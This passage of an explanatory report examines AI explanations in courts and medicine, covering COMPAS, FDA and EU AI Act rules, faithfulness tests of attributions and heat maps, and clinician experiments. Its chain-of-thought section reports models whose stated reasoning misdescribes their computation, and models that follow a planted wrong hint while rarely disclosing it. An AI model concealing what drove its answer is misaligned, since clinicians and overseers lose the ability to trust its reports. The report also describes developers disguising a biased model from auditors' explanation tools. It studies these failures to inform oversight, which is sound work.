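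These limits are hard to apply together, because a judge who decides that supervision in the community is unsafe has usually decided on prison. Loomis's judge had ruled out probation partly because of the risk assessment. The court upheld the sentence because the judge later said it would have been the same without COMPAS. The US Supreme Court declined to hear the case in 2017.

The "independent" factors can also overlap with the COMPAS score. The Supreme Court of Wisconsin noted that these scores are based largely on criminal history, so a judge who cites a defendant's record and then treats a high score as reinforcing it has partly counted the record twice.

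### Do the warnings help a judge evaluate a score?

The court ordered that every presentence report containing a COMPAS assessment should list the limits on its use and give five warnings:

- Northpointe has invoked trade secrecy to avoid disclosing how COMPAS weighs factors or calculates scores.
- The scores come from group data, so they can identify groups of high-risk offenders but not a particular high-risk individual.
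- Some studies have raised the question of whether COMPAS disproportionately rates minority offenders as high-risk.
- COMPAS compares defendants with a national sample, and nobody has yet completed a validation study for Wisconsin. Such tools need constant monitoring and updating.
- Northpointe developed COMPAS to help the corrections department with treatment, supervision and parole, not for sentencing.

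A judge who reads these warnings has good reasons for caution but still can't evaluate a defendant's score. Suppose a Black defendant scores 8. The third warning suggests that the score may be too high, but the judge doesn't know whether to treat it as a 7, treat it as a 5, or leave it alone, and the first warning implies that she can't find out. None of the five warnings includes a measure of accuracy, although the court had some. A guide that the state cited put COMPAS's predictive validity between 0.50 and 0.73. If these are AUC values, as seems likely, they range from no better than guessing to moderately good.

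The warnings are also the same on every report, so a judge reads identical text about a correct score of 8 and an 8 caused by a typing error. The warnings might lower her trust in COMPAS as a whole, but they don't help her tell good scores from bad ones, which appropriate reliance requires. She would learn more from the reoffending rate of Wisconsin offenders with each score, and from a list of the answers that raised this defendant's score the most. The court did not ask for either, or require anyone to test whether the warnings change how judges sentence.

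Two justices who agreed with the result wrote separately. Chief Justice Patience Roggensack clarified that judges may "consider" COMPAS but not "rely" on it, a distinction that would be hard to observe from outside. Justice Shirley Abrahamson would have required judges to discuss the tool's strengths, weaknesses and relevance on the record in each case. This requirement would have been more demanding, but her own account suggests that few judges could have met it. The justices had repeatedly asked both sides' lawyers how COMPAS works and had received few answers. The court had also refused Northpointe's request to submit a brief, although Abrahamson thought the court needed all the help it could get.

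### US medical software that avoids review

The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates medical devices in the United States, including some software. The 21st Century Cures Act of 2016 excludes software that advises clinicians from the definition of a device if it meets four conditions. The software must not analyse medical images or signals, and it must work from medical information, such as diagnoses and test results. It must support the decisions of a health professional, not a patient, and it must be intended to let her "independently review the basis" for its recommendations, so that she does not rely primarily on them.

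The first condition rules out chest X-ray software, however good its explanations are. For software that works from patient records, the fourth condition often matters most. FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), which the agency issued on January 29, sets out how to meet it. Companies should describe in plain language:

- what the software is for, and for which clinicians and patients
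- which data it needs about a patient
- how they developed it, on what data, and how it performed in clinical studies
- anything unusual about the case at hand, such as missing or unexpected data

The guidance adds that clinicians will understand a recommendation better if they can see how the software applied its logic to the patient. Companies should provide enough background even if the software is complex or proprietary, but they do not have to publish the formula.

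In one FDA example, software that lists treatments for advanced kidney disease meets the condition because the doctor can see which clinical guidelines it follows, how her patient's details match them, and whether any expected data were missing. In another, a program suggests what to do after a mammogram. Its developers trained it on 100,000 cases from 10 sites and summarised its performance using later cancer detection rates. It fails the condition because the doctor cannot see which parts of the medical record it used, which variables most influenced the recommendation, or details such as the ethnicity and breast density of the patients in the data. The FDA therefore regulates it as a device.

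The mammogram program falls under FDA oversight even though it has evidence from real outcomes, while the kidney program can be sold without the agency reviewing its accuracy. US law thus allows an explanation to replace an outside check on reliability. This is reasonable only if clinicians who see the basis of a bad recommendation usually notice that it is bad, but in experiments they have often failed to spot biased models.

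Companies do not have to show that clinicians notice, because the legal test is what the software is intended to enable. FDA guidance adds only that developers "may need to perform usability testing" in some cases. The guidance is not binding, so a company may meet the condition in another way. Under this rule, the explanation goes to the clinician, and the patient has no right to it.

The agency recognises that people under time pressure tend to follow automated advice (automation bias). It therefore holds that software for urgent decisions cannot meet the fourth condition, because the clinician would not have time to review anything. So a sepsis alarm, for example, is a device. The National Law Review points out that many healthcare situations could count as time-critical, which leaves companies with some legal risk.

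In other respects the 2026 guidance is more relaxed. Software that gives one specific recommendation instead of several options formally fails the third condition, but the FDA no longer intends to enforce its rules if only one option is clinically appropriate and the software meets the other conditions. For example, the FDA would not enforce them against a program that predicts future heart problems from weight, smoking, blood pressure and a blood test, but it would still regulate one that used the same data to predict a problem in the next 24 hours. The law firm McDermott Will & Schulte concluded in *FDA loosens the reins* (2026) that companies can now sell more products without FDA review. More patients therefore depend on clinicians to review what the software shows them.

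### The EU's AI Act

Unlike the US rule, the EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, does not exempt a system from other checks just because it comes with an explanation. A "high-risk" system must meet requirements on accuracy, data and risk management as well as on transparency and human oversight. Annex III of the Act lists AI that helps a court establish facts or apply the law as high-risk. AI in a medical device usually qualifies through Annex I, which covers products that already have their own safety laws.

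Article 13 of the EU AI Act, as adopted in 2024, requires a high-risk system to be transparent enough for the organisation using it to interpret its output and use it appropriately. The developer must supply instructions that cover the system's accuracy and known risks. "Where applicable", the instructions must also describe any information the system can provide to explain its output. This wording suggests that an opaque model can comply if a hospital or court can interpret its results in some other way.

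Article 14 requires the developer to design the system so that the people overseeing it can understand its limits, interpret its output, stay aware of automation bias, and override it. The article sets no test of how often doctors or judges catch the system's mistakes. An amendment, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), relaxed a general duty to train staff. Organisations must now support their staff's "AI literacy" but need not guarantee that anyone reaches a particular level.

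Only Article 86 gives a right to the person affected. Someone who faces a decision based on the output of an Annex III system can ask the organisation that made the decision for "clear and meaningful explanations". The decision must have legal or similarly serious effects, and the person must believe that it harmed their health, safety or fundamental rights. The online guide *EU AI Act Article 86* points out that the right applies even when a human made the final decision. A defendant could therefore use it if a judge's sentence was based on a risk score.

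He would receive an account of the AI's role in the procedure and of the main elements of the decision. This is closer to a justification of the sentence than to an explanation of the model. The article does not expressly entitle him to know how many points a missed hearing added. It also does not require anyone to show that the explanation is faithful or that he understood it.

The EU AI Act's right to an explanation does not generally extend to AI in medical devices, because it covers only systems listed in Annex III. That list includes a few medical systems, such as software for emergency patient triage and systems that public authorities use to decide who is eligible for healthcare. A patient could demand an explanation if triage software gave her low priority, but not if X-ray software missed her tumour.

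| | AI that assists a court | AI in a medical device |
|---|---|---|
| Usual route to high-risk status | Annex III | Annex I |
| Start of the transparency and oversight rules | December 2, 2027 | August 2, 2028 |
| Explanation for the person affected (Article 86) | Yes | Only if the system is also in Annex III |

The 2026 amendment postponed the original dates to these two, but left it unclear when Article 86 takes effect. In the amended text reproduced in Holistic AI's *Article 113*, the Act applies in general from August 2, 2026, and the postponement covers only certain sections of Chapter III. Article 86 is not in those sections, so it is formally in force. But it applies only to high-risk systems, and the rules that classify systems as high-risk are postponed. A court could therefore reasonably decide that nobody can use the right until December 2027.

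Other provisions could delay or weaken the rules, especially in medicine. A company that has sold even one unit of a medical AI model before August 2028 can generally keep selling that model without meeting the new requirements, as long as the design does not change significantly. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030 in any case. The European Commission, the European Union's executive body, must also specify by August 2027 where existing product laws protect people equally well. For those products, the Commission can limit several of the Act's requirements, including Articles 13 and 14.

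Companies also lack most of the technical standards that would help them show compliance. By October 2026, standards bodies had published one for high-risk systems, according to an update that month to European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025). It covers how companies manage quality, not whether users can understand an output.

### A formula is not an explanation

In February 2025, the EU's Court of Justice ruled on what makes an explanation meaningful in the case *Dun & Bradstreet Austria*. A mobile phone company had refused a customer a contract costing €10 a month because an automated credit check rated her a poor risk. She asked the credit agency how it had reached this result, relying on the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, which entitles people to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in automated decisions.

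The court held that the agency had to explain, concisely and intelligibly, the procedure and principles it had "actually applied" to her data. The agency could not meet this duty by handing over a complex formula or describing every step of the calculation, because neither would be easy enough to understand. But a counterfactual explanation, telling her how much the result would have changed if her personal data had been different, might be enough.

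The words "actually applied" in effect require a faithful explanation of the agency's model, so a merely plausible one does not satisfy the ruling. The judges did not specify how to check whether an explanation is faithful, or require evidence that customers understand it.

They also treated secrecy differently than the Wisconsin court did. A company that claims a trade secret must give the disputed information to the data protection authority or a court, which decides how much the person may see. Under this procedure, someone independent would at least have examined a formula like Northpointe's before refusing to let Loomis see it.

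Few patients or defendants can use the ruling directly, because the right concerns decisions made solely by automated means, and a doctor or judge normally makes the final decision. But in a 2023 case about the German credit agency SCHUFA, the Court of Justice held that producing a score can itself count as an automated decision if the recipient draws strongly on it. This might cover a hospital whose staff almost always follow the software. A separate EU directive governs personal data in criminal cases, and it does not include the same right to information about the logic behind a decision. Judges may still use the 2025 ruling's reasoning to interpret "clear and meaningful explanations" in the AI Act.

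### When judges use AI themselves

Recent court policies deal mostly with language models that judges might use for research, summaries or drafting. In England and Wales, the October 2026 position statement keeps AI in a supporting role, and official guidance from 2025 makes judges personally responsible for everything they issue in their own name. But under that guidance, judges do not generally have to describe the research or preparatory work behind a judgment, so a defendant may never learn that AI was involved.

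A stricter 2025 policy from the High Court of Kerala, in India, bars judges in the state's district courts from using AI to reach any finding, order or judgment. Courts must also record each use of an AI tool and how a person verified the result. An auditor could inspect these records, but the policy does not entitle the parties to an explanation of the tool's output.

The judge's duty to give reasons is an older protection for defendants. In England and Wales, the Sentencing Act 2020 requires the court to state its reasons for a sentence in open court and in ordinary language. In Wisconsin, failing to explain the reasoning behind a sentence is an error that a higher court can correct. The explanation is for the defendant and the public, and it must cover the facts and aims behind the sentence.

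A judge's duty to give reasons applies whether or not the judge used software, and it does not depend on anyone understanding a model. But the stated reasons may be incomplete. In State v. Loomis, the judge mentioned the COMPAS score at sentencing and later said it had made no difference. The higher court had no way to test whether this was true.

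## Tests of whether explanations describe the model truly

The EU's Court of Justice wants companies to explain the procedure they "actually applied", but nobody can tell by reading an explanation whether it describes that procedure. Researchers have to change the model or its inputs and see whether the explanation responds as it should. These tests measure faithfulness and do not involve doctors or judges.

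An explanation that misdescribes the model cannot justify trust in it. For example, X-ray software might produce heat maps that always highlight the sharpest edges in the image. A doctor who saw the outline of a suspicious shadow highlighted would trust the software's score more, even if an update had ruined the classifier, because the heat map would look the same.

### How attribution divides up a score

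Many of the tests concern feature attribution, the general name for methods such as SHAP that divide a score among the inputs. Here are the estimates of an invented cancer model with two inputs:

| Spot on the X-ray | Smoker | Estimated risk |
|---|---|---|
| No | No | 5% |
| No | Yes | 15% |
| Yes | No | 35% |
| Yes | Yes | 65% |

The prediction is 65% for a patient with both risk factors and 5% for a patient with neither, so SHAP has a difference of 60 points to divide between the factors. It adds the factors in every possible order and averages the results. Smoking adds 10 points if it comes first (from 5% to 15%) and 30 if it comes second (from 35% to 65%), which averages 20. The spot adds 30 or 50, which averages 40. The two averages add up to the full 60 points, a property called completeness.

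The model would have given this patient 35% if she had never smoked, but a doctor who reads "smoking: 20 points" may conclude that it would have given her 45%. The SHAP value is correct, but it averages the effect of smoking over different orders of adding the features, so it doesn't show what the model would have predicted if she had never smoked.

LIME, which fits a simple formula to the model's outputs on altered versions of the case, chooses the formula that makes this total as small as possible:

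sum of (model's output − formula's output)² × closeness to the real case + penalty for complexity

For images, many methods start from the gradient, which is how much the score would change if each pixel changed very slightly. If a model's score is w₁x₁ + w₂x₂, the gradient is the two weights, which describe the model exactly. In a neural network, the gradient is different for every image and may describe the model's behavior only for tiny changes.

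### Heat maps of a scrambled model

In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) tested heat maps by replacing a trained image classifier's weights with random numbers, one layer after another, until it had lost everything it had learned. They redrew the heat maps at each stage. A map that describes what the model learned should change a great deal.

Maps from Guided Backpropagation and Guided Grad-CAM stayed almost the same throughout. Maps from the plain gradient and from Grad-CAM changed as they should. Integrated Gradients adds up gradients between a blank image and the real one. The numbers behind its map changed, but a person could still make out the bird after the researchers scrambled several parts of the network.

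In another test, Adebayo and colleagues shuffled the labels in the training data, so the model could only memorise which image had which label. Some maps still highlighted plausible parts of the image. In medicine, this would be like a map looking convincing even though the model learned from CT scans with randomly assigned diagnoses. The maps that failed looked much like the output of an edge detector, a program that traces outlines without using a model.

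A map that passes these tests depends on the model, but it may still be a poor guide to the model's reasons. Rudin shows two maps for a photograph of a husky, one explaining why it might be a husky and the other why it might be a flute, and they look essentially the same.

### Hidden bias and formal limits

SHAP and LIME both test a model on artificially altered cases, which often look unlike any real person. Slack, Hilgard and colleagues showed in *Fooling LIME and SHAP* (2019) that a dishonest developer can exploit this difference. Using records of 6,172 defendants from Broward County, Florida, they built one model that predicted reoffending from race alone and disguised it so that the explanations listed harmless factors instead. An auditor who relied on those explanations might have approved the model, but comparing its predictions for Black and white defendants would have revealed the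 bias.

Attribution can also mislead when everyone is honest. Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022), in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, proved this for a group of methods that includes SHAP and Integrated Gradients. A simplified example shows the problem. Two models estimate a patient's risk from one blood test, and the patient's result is 6:

| Blood test result | Model A | Model B |
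|---|---|---|
| 5 | 20% | 40% |
| 6 | 30% | 30% |
| 7 | 40% | 20% |

Assume that each model's average estimate over all patients is also 30%. Because each model has only one input, completeness requires that input's attribution to equal the patient's estimate minus the average, which is zero for both models. A higher blood test result would still raise the patient's estimated risk under model A and lower it under model B, but a doctor might take the zero to mean that the test doesn't matter.

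The theorem generalises this example. Someone who uses only the attribution to decide between two descriptions of how a model behaves near a case cannot be sure of doing better than a coin toss. The proof requires a model flexible enough to behave one way near the case and another way elsewhere, as neural networks can, so it does not apply to a simple points table such as the Public Safety Assessment.

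The theorem concerns the worst case, and real models might be easier to explain. Bilodeau and colleagues therefore trained ten neural networks on each of several standard datasets and tested whether explanation methods could be used to predict if raising an input would raise the output, and if the output was sensitive to that input. SHAP and Integrated Gradients did little better than guessing. Gradients and LIME could do better on simple tables of data, but no method did much better than guessing on images.

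People in medicine do draw such conclusions from attributions. Bilodeau and colleagues cite a study of clinical trials that took attributions near zero to mean that certain eligibility rules had no effect on the survival results. They recommend testing the model directly. A developer who wants to know how the model's output changes if the blood test rises from 6 to 7 can change the number and run the model again. Answering many questions this way takes many runs, but the answers are true of the model.

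*The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) proves that when a model's inputs are strongly correlated, no ranking of their importance can be faithful, stable and complete at once, where complete means that it ranks every input against every other. For example, age and number of past offences tend to rise together, so one model might rely mostly on age while another, equally accurate and trained on nearly the same data, relies mostly on past offences. The same ranking would be wrong for at least one of them, so a faithful ranking has to change when a court replaces one model with the other. A defendant could therefore receive a different main reason for his score after a routine update, even if the score hardly changes.

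How often attributions fail depends on the data. In *Metamorphic Testing with the Rashomon Set* (2026), SHAP and LIME each failed a faithfulness check 6% of the time on models of house prices, but on models of wine quality SHAP failed 26% of the time and LIME 20%. A hospital therefore cannot assume a method that worked on one dataset will work on its own patient data.

### Recent tests on chest X-rays

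The newest medical systems include vision-language models, which take an image and a question and write an answer. In *Attention Without Grounding*, Sadanandan and Behzadan (2026) tested whether heat maps show which parts of an X-ray these models use. They divided each image into small squares, usually 256, covered one square at a time and recorded how much the model's preference for its answer weakened. They then compared the squares that mattered with those the heat map highlighted.

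A faithful map would give a correlation close to 1. The correlations were between −0.05 and −0.17 for three versions of MedGemma, a medical model, and for the general-purpose model Qwen3-VL. Another medical model, LLaVA-RAD, scored +0.14, but it gave the same answer 99.1% of the time without seeing the image, so there was almost nothing for a map to explain. On another set of X-rays, the MedGemma correlations were about +0.06. The maps therefore seem roughly unrelated to what drives the answers, not reliably opposite to it.

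Sadanandan and Behzadan also compared the maps with outlines that radiologists had drawn around the abnormalities. No map from a vision-language model had more than 22% of its weight inside the outlines. Two ordinary X-ray classifiers passed this test because their maps matched the outlines better than chance. But one of them had only about 21% of its map's weight inside the outlines, so a map can pass and still show only roughly where the abnormality is.

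*Rethinking Visual Attribution for Chest X-ray Reasoning in Large Vision Language Models* (2026) also found that none of 11 existing methods was consistently faithful, even on images where the researchers had confirmed that the marked region affected the answer. Their own method, MedFocus, did much better. When the model reasoned before it answered, the regions MedFocus chose overlapped the correct ones by 53% on one dataset, compared with 24% for a variant of Grad-CAM. MedFocus changes the image and tests how the answer changes, instead of reading the model's internal signals. This is close to what Bilodeau and colleagues recommend.

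The tests are open to dispute. A common one masks the words that an explanation ranks highest. *SCM-based Fairness and Faithful Explainability for Legal Document Classification* (2026) uses it on legal texts. If the prediction changes sharply, researchers conclude that those words mattered. They can also keep only those words and check whether the prediction stays the same. But masking creates inputs unlike anything in the training data, so the model may react to the unfamiliar gap instead of the missing information.

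The design of the test can affect which explanation looks faithful. *Faithful Faithfulness Evaluations* (2026), a case study on breast MRI, warns that results depend on the size of the masked patches and on what replaces them. *Feature salience* (2026) points out that attribution methods tend to highlight whatever stands out visually. Brain lesions often stand out from surrounding tissue, so a map can highlight a lesion whether or not the model used it. Researchers who test heat maps by pasting bright artificial lesions into scans may therefore overrate the maps' faithfulness.

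*Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* (2026) argues that calling an explanation "faithful" is incomplete without specifying which claim it makes about the model. In the smoking example, SHAP's averages were correct, but using them to infer what would happen without smoking gave the wrong answer. A hospital that buys software with "faithful explanations" should ask which claim about the model the seller tested.

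### Does written reasoning reveal what drove the answer?

Language models can write out their reasoning step by step before they answer, which researchers call chain of thought. These steps can differ from the calculation that produces the answer. Researchers traced how the model Claude 3.5 Haiku added 36 and 59, and found that it combined a calculation with a kind of memorised table of approximate sums. When asked how it had done the sum, its explanation was the school method of adding the digits and carrying the one.

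Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) use this example in *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* and set out what faithful reasoning requires. Changing a step should be able to change the answer, the answer should depend on the steps, and the steps should leave out no important cause. They also ask for sound logic, though they accept that a faithful account of a model that reasons badly would contain bad reasoning. Medical researchers often take faithfulness for granted. Barez and colleagues had a language model classify 1,000 recent papers on chain of thought, and 14 of the 35 on medicine relied on chain of thought as a true account of how the model works.

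The most relevant medical test is in *Faithful or Just Plausible?* (Afolabi, Afolabi and colleagues, 2026), which gave 100 medical exam questions to three commercial models. Each model had to quote, for every step of its reasoning, the words in the question that the step relied on. When the researchers blacked out those words and asked again, the answer changed only about 10% of the time.

This result is weaker evidence of unfaithfulness than it seems. An exam question usually contains several clues to the same diagnosis, so a model that uses all of them may still answer correctly when one is removed. Afolabi and colleagues acknowledge that removing one step at a time gives a lower bound. They also report that blacking out steps helped more often than it hurt, but they calculated the rate of help only from questions the model had first got wrong, and ChatGPT-5 had only eight of these. With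 steps blacked out, overall accuracy fell slightly for all three models.

Their other main test is more worrying. The researchers added a line to each question stating that a particular wrong option was correct:

| Model | Accuracy without a hint | Chose the wrong option in the hint | Fall in accuracy | Mentioned the hint |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT-5 | 92% | 74% | 65 points | Almost never |
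| Claude 4.1 Opus | 86% | 80% | 69 points | 51% of the time |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 89% | 85% | 74 points | Almost never |

The models usually followed the hint and gave medical reasons for the wrong answer. A doctor reading ChatGPT's or Gemini's reasons would have had almost no way to know that the hint had led to them. Something similar could happen if a referral letter names the wrong disease, although a blunt statement of the answer probably influences a model more than a colleague's guess would. The researchers searched for mentions of the hint with an automatic pattern, which may have missed subtle ones. The same models were hardly affected when the correct answers in the example questions were always in the same position, a trick that had misled older models. The companies have since released newer models, so these percentages may be out of date.

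Tests on general questions give a wide range of results. In a 2025 experiment that Barez and colleagues review, Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged the hints it had used about 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1 about 39%. *Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) tested 12 models with publicly available weights on 498 questions from science and many other subjects, using six kinds of hint. When a hint changed the answer, models acknowledged it 40% to 90% of the time, depending on the model. Training method predicted the rate better than model size did. The figures also depend on how replies are classified, since three methods applied to the same replies gave overall rates up to 13 percentage points apart.

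These models write a long "thinking" passage before a shorter final answer. Young's keyword search found acknowledgements in about 87.5% of the thinking passages but only 28.6% of the answers. Young suspects that the models suppress the acknowledgements, though short answers may just leave more out. A doctor who sees only the final answer would usually not see an acknowledgement.

Some researchers think hint tests make reasoning look worse than it is. *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) found that hints often changed the answer by changing the written steps, even when those steps did not mention the hint. This is evidence against the view that written reasoning is useless. But a doctor who reads those steps still won't learn about the hint, and knowing about it would make her doubt the answer.

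*A rubric landscape for evaluating clinical reasoning in large language models* (2026) points out that a reply can be correct and complete even if its stated reasons did not produce it. The review therefore recommends separate experiments on faithfulness. It notes that existing medical experiments of this kind use multiple-choice questions, whereas doctors mostly ask for free-text advice.

### Rudin's case for interpretable models

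Rudin would avoid these problems by using models that need no separate explanation. She argues that if a simple explanation matched a complicated model in every case, the court or hospital could discard the model and use the explanation. Since the explanation is simpler, it must be wrong somewhere. If it agrees with the model 90% of the time, a judge who reads 100 explanations gets about ten that are wrong and doesn't know which ones. Even in the other 90, the explanation may reach the model's prediction in a different way than the model did.

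This is a strong argument against using one simple model to stand in for a complicated one. It is weaker against a statement about a single case, which can be short and exactly true. For example, anyone with access to the model can check the statement "If she had never smoked, the score would have been 47%." Rudin replies that counterfactuals like this don't help a judge or doctor adjust the score for facts outside the database.

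Her main example of an alternative is a list of rules for predicting whether someone will be arrested within two years:

1. If the person is a man aged 18 to 20, predict an arrest.
2. Otherwise, if the person is aged 21 to 23 and has two or three prior offences, predict an arrest.
3. Otherwise, if the person has more than three prior offences, predict an arrest.
4. Otherwise, predict no arrest.

A program called CORELS found this list by searching for the one that minimises:

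share of people misclassified + λ × number of rules

Here λ is the penalty for each extra rule. If λ is 0.01, a rule must reduce the error rate by at least one percentage point to be included. On data from Broward County, the list's true and false positive rates were similar to those of COMPAS.

COMPAS is only moderately accurate, so matching it does not make the list a good basis for sentencing. The list predicts an arrest for every man aged 18 to 20, even one with no record. But a defendant's lawyer can see this rule in a few seconds and object to it, which she could not do with COMPAS's secret weights.

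Rudin suspects that simple, accurate models exist for many problems. A limited amount of data usually fits many different models almost equally well, and if there are enough of them, at least one is probably simple. This is a reason to look for a simple model, but it doesn't prove that one exists. Companies may not look, because it is hard to charge for a rule list that anyone can copy. Rudin suggests banning black boxes from certain high-stakes decisions if an interpretable model performs equally well. A weaker rule would make sellers report how accurate the interpretable alternatives are.

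On tables of meaningful facts, there is good evidence that interpretable models lose little or no accuracy, including the readable pneumonia model that Caruana and colleagues built. Rudin also cites a 2018 credit-scoring competition that asked for black boxes with explanations, in which interpretable models did just as well. Some comparisons are weaker evidence. *Does the Model Say What the Data Says?* (Salgado, Kendall and Ceberio, 2025) reports that a small decision tree predicted diabetes correctly for 77.9% of patients and a neural network for 72.7%, but the test included only about 154 people, so the difference is eight patients.

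### Images and free text

Interpretable models are harder to build for images and free text than for short lists of facts. Bektaş and Gönen (2025) support interpretable models in *Machine Learning for Medicine Must Be Interpretable, Shareable, Reproducible and Accountable*, but concede that simple scoring systems and rules may lack accuracy on complex data such as images.

For images, Rudin proposes a neural network that compares parts of a new picture with typical parts of training pictures. To identify a sparrow, it might match the head, throat and feathers to stored examples and add up the similarities. The examples and similarities are part of the calculation itself, not an explanation that another program adds later. Rudin reports that these networks are about as accurate as the opaque ones they came from. A radiologist could see that the network matched a shadow to an earlier tumour,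 but not why it judged the two to be similar.

For free text, the most ambitious attempt is Steerling-8B, described by the company Guide Labs in *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (Madsen, Ismail and colleagues, 2026). The developers labelled over a trillion words and word fragments with about 33,000 concepts that people can understand. They built a language model whose score for each possible next word is an exact sum of contributions from these concepts and a remainder. A user can see which concepts contributed to a word, reduce a concept's contribution, and see how the text changes.

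Steerling-8B scored within about 10% of the average of similar-sized models trained with 2 to 16 times as much computing power. Madsen and colleagues also found that the penalty for adding the concepts did not grow as the models got bigger. This is the best evidence so far against the view that free text requires an opaque model, although it comes from the developers' own tests and Steerling-8B is small. Steerling-8B is also less transparent than a rule list, because part of each prediction goes through the remainder, which has no human labels, and a large neural network still determines which concepts are present. A doctor might learn that the concept "heart failure" raised the chance of a recommendation without learning why the model applied that concept.

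### Faithful but useless

An explanation can be perfectly faithful to a model and still be useless to a doctor, as a printout of every weight in an X-ray classifier would be. In *Interpretability Can Be Actionable*, Orgad, Barez and colleagues (2026) argue similarly that a heat map shows which pixels were active, but a radiologist needs to know whether the diagnosis depends on clinically relevant features. They want researchers to judge explanations by what people can do with them, which tests of faithfulness do not measure.

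Readers can also draw false conclusions from a true explanation. *EXSUM* (Zhou, Ribeiro and Shah, 2022) studied a model that decides whether film reviews are positive. In one review, SHAP gave the word "memorable" a high score of 0.48. The model gave at least as much weight to even more positive words, such as "flawless", only 3.1% of the time, though a reader of that one explanation would naturally expect it to do so in general. A doctor who learns how a model works from correct explanations of a few patients' cases could make the same mistake.

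## Experiments with clinicians

Even a faithful explanation can mislead its reader, so researchers have to test how explanations affect decisions. Several teams have given clinicians a mix of good and bad AI advice on simulated cases and compared how well the clinicians did when the advice came with different explanations or none.

### Heat maps of a biased model

The US exemption for software that shows the basis of its recommendations is safe only if clinicians notice when that basis is bad. In a 2023 *JAMA* study, Jabbour and colleagues tested whether they do. They showed 457 hospital doctors, nurse practitioners and physician assistants the symptoms, test results and chest X-rays of patients with acute respiratory failure. The clinicians judged how likely the cause was to be pneumonia, heart failure or chronic obstructive pulmonary disease.

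Each clinician was meant to assess two patients alone and six with an AI model's estimates. Three of the six estimates came from a standard model and three from a model the researchers had deliberately biased. About half the clinicians, chosen at random, also saw heat maps.

The University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations* describes one biased model that researchers trained to predict age but presented as predicting pneumonia. It gave a high probability of pneumonia to anyone aged 80 or over, and its heat maps highlighted signs of age, such as low bone density, instead of the lungs. The clinicians had as good a reason to overrule the AI as Ferrario and Loi's imaginary dermatologist, but some still diagnosed pneumonia.

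On their own, the clinicians were 73.0% accurate. The models changed this by the following numbers of percentage points:

| | Without heat maps | With heat maps |
|---|---|---|
| Standard model | +2.9 | +4.4 |
| Biased model | −11.3 | −9.1 |

The heat maps seemed to undo 2.3 points of the damage from the biased model, but the difference was not statistically significant (95% confidence interval −2.7 to 7.2). They may have made things slightly worse, done nothing, or undone almost two-thirds of the damage. They very probably did not undo all of it, since the confidence interval for the damage with heat maps had a lower bound of 4.9 points. The study is good evidence that heat maps are not a sufficient safeguard, but it does not show that they are useless.

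The experiment is also close to the manipulation test for warranted trust, because the researchers changed the model's quality and observed how clinicians responded. Clinicians' accuracy was 14.2 points lower with the biased model than with the standard model when they saw no heat maps, and 13.5 points lower when they did. If the heat maps had made trust respond to quality, the drop should have been much smaller among clinicians who saw them.

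But Jabbour and colleagues measured accuracy, not trust. A clinician may have trusted the biased model less and still raised her own estimate because of it. Jabbour also points out that clinicians have to understand what an explanation means. A computer scientist who sees a bright patch over the spine may suspect that the model is using bone density, but a hospital doctor may not know how to interpret it.

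### Prescribing in intensive care

In *Quantifying the impact of AI recommendations with explanations on prescription decision making*, Nagendran, Festor and colleagues (2023) studied a decision with no agreed right answer. They asked 86 intensive care doctors to choose doses of fluid and of a vasopressor, a drug that raises blood pressure, for simulated patients with sepsis. Each doctor saw 16 patients. Depending on the patient, the doctor either had no help or saw the doses other doctors had chosen, an AI's recommended doses, or the AI's doses with feature weights.

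The AI's recommendation shifted the fluid dose by an average of 90 ml an hour without an explanation and 85 ml with one. The vasopressor dose shifted by the same amount either way. Doctors spent about 80 seconds on each patient whether or not they had an explanation.

The study cannot show whether these shifts would have helped patients, because the right dose was not known. Some of the doctors commented that the factors the AI cited as reasons did not seem physiologically plausible. Yet on average, the doctors moved about as far towards the AI's doses when it gave reasons as when it gave none.

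The doctors rated the explanations' usefulness at about 2 out of 5, and a doctor's rating did not predict how closely she followed the explained advice. Nagendran and colleagues note that feature weights are a basic kind of explanation. They also suggest that the recommendation alone may already have persuaded every doctor who was open to it.

Nagendran and colleagues' later eye-tracking study used a more lifelike setting, with a mannequin, a working monitor and an experimenter playing the nurse. Unsafe advice drew more attention, but the explanations did not clearly do so. The researchers also counted blinks, because people tend to blink less when they concentrate. The physicians blinked about 12 times a minute while looking at the patient, chart and monitor, and about 24 times a minute while looking at the AI's screen. This suggests they read the AI's output less carefully than the clinical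 information.

The physicians did not adopt the unsafe vasopressor doses. Their final doses were on average 0.30 micrograms per kilogram per minute away from the unsafe advice, compared with 0.04 from the safe advice. For fluids, their final doses were about as close to the unsafe advice (155 ml an hour away) as to the safe advice (171 ml). They may have been less alert to bad advice about fluids, or the unsafe fluid doses may have been closer to what they would have chosen anyway. The screen showed all four explanations at once, so nobody can tell whether any one of them helped. Testing each separately would have required at least ten experimental conditions.

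### Written explanations and heat maps

Kayser, Menzat and colleagues (2024), in *Fool Me Once?*, compared heat maps with written explanations. They recruited 85 doctors and medical students who had learned to read chest X-rays but were not radiologists. Each read 80 X-rays with AI suggestions that were right 70% of the time. Equal shares of the suggestions came with no explanation, a heat map, a written explanation, or both. The model had learned to write from real radiology reports, so its explanations sounded like a colleague's.

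Written explanations alone led to significant overreliance. Adding a heat map reduced it, possibly because a doctor who reads about a shadow in the lower right lung can check whether the map highlights that area. The combination was the most useful format overall.

Three radiologists also rated how much of each explanation was factually correct. This is different from faithfulness, because an explanation can describe an X-ray accurately and still misdescribe how the model reached its answer. The effect of an explanation depended on whether its quality matched the quality of the advice:

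| | Explanation mostly correct | Explanation mostly incorrect |
|---|---|---|
| AI right | Helps the doctor accept good advice | Makes her doubt good advice |
| AI wrong | Makes bad advice convincing | Reveals that the advice is bad |

In one case, the AI wrongly suggested bleeding in the lungs, but the radiologists rated its explanations highly, and participants who saw them tended to agree with the AI. In another, it wrongly suggested a partly collapsed lung, and its poor explanations helped participants notice the mistake. An AI that describes images better will not necessarily be safer, because its explanations could give fewer clues that a diagnosis is wrong.

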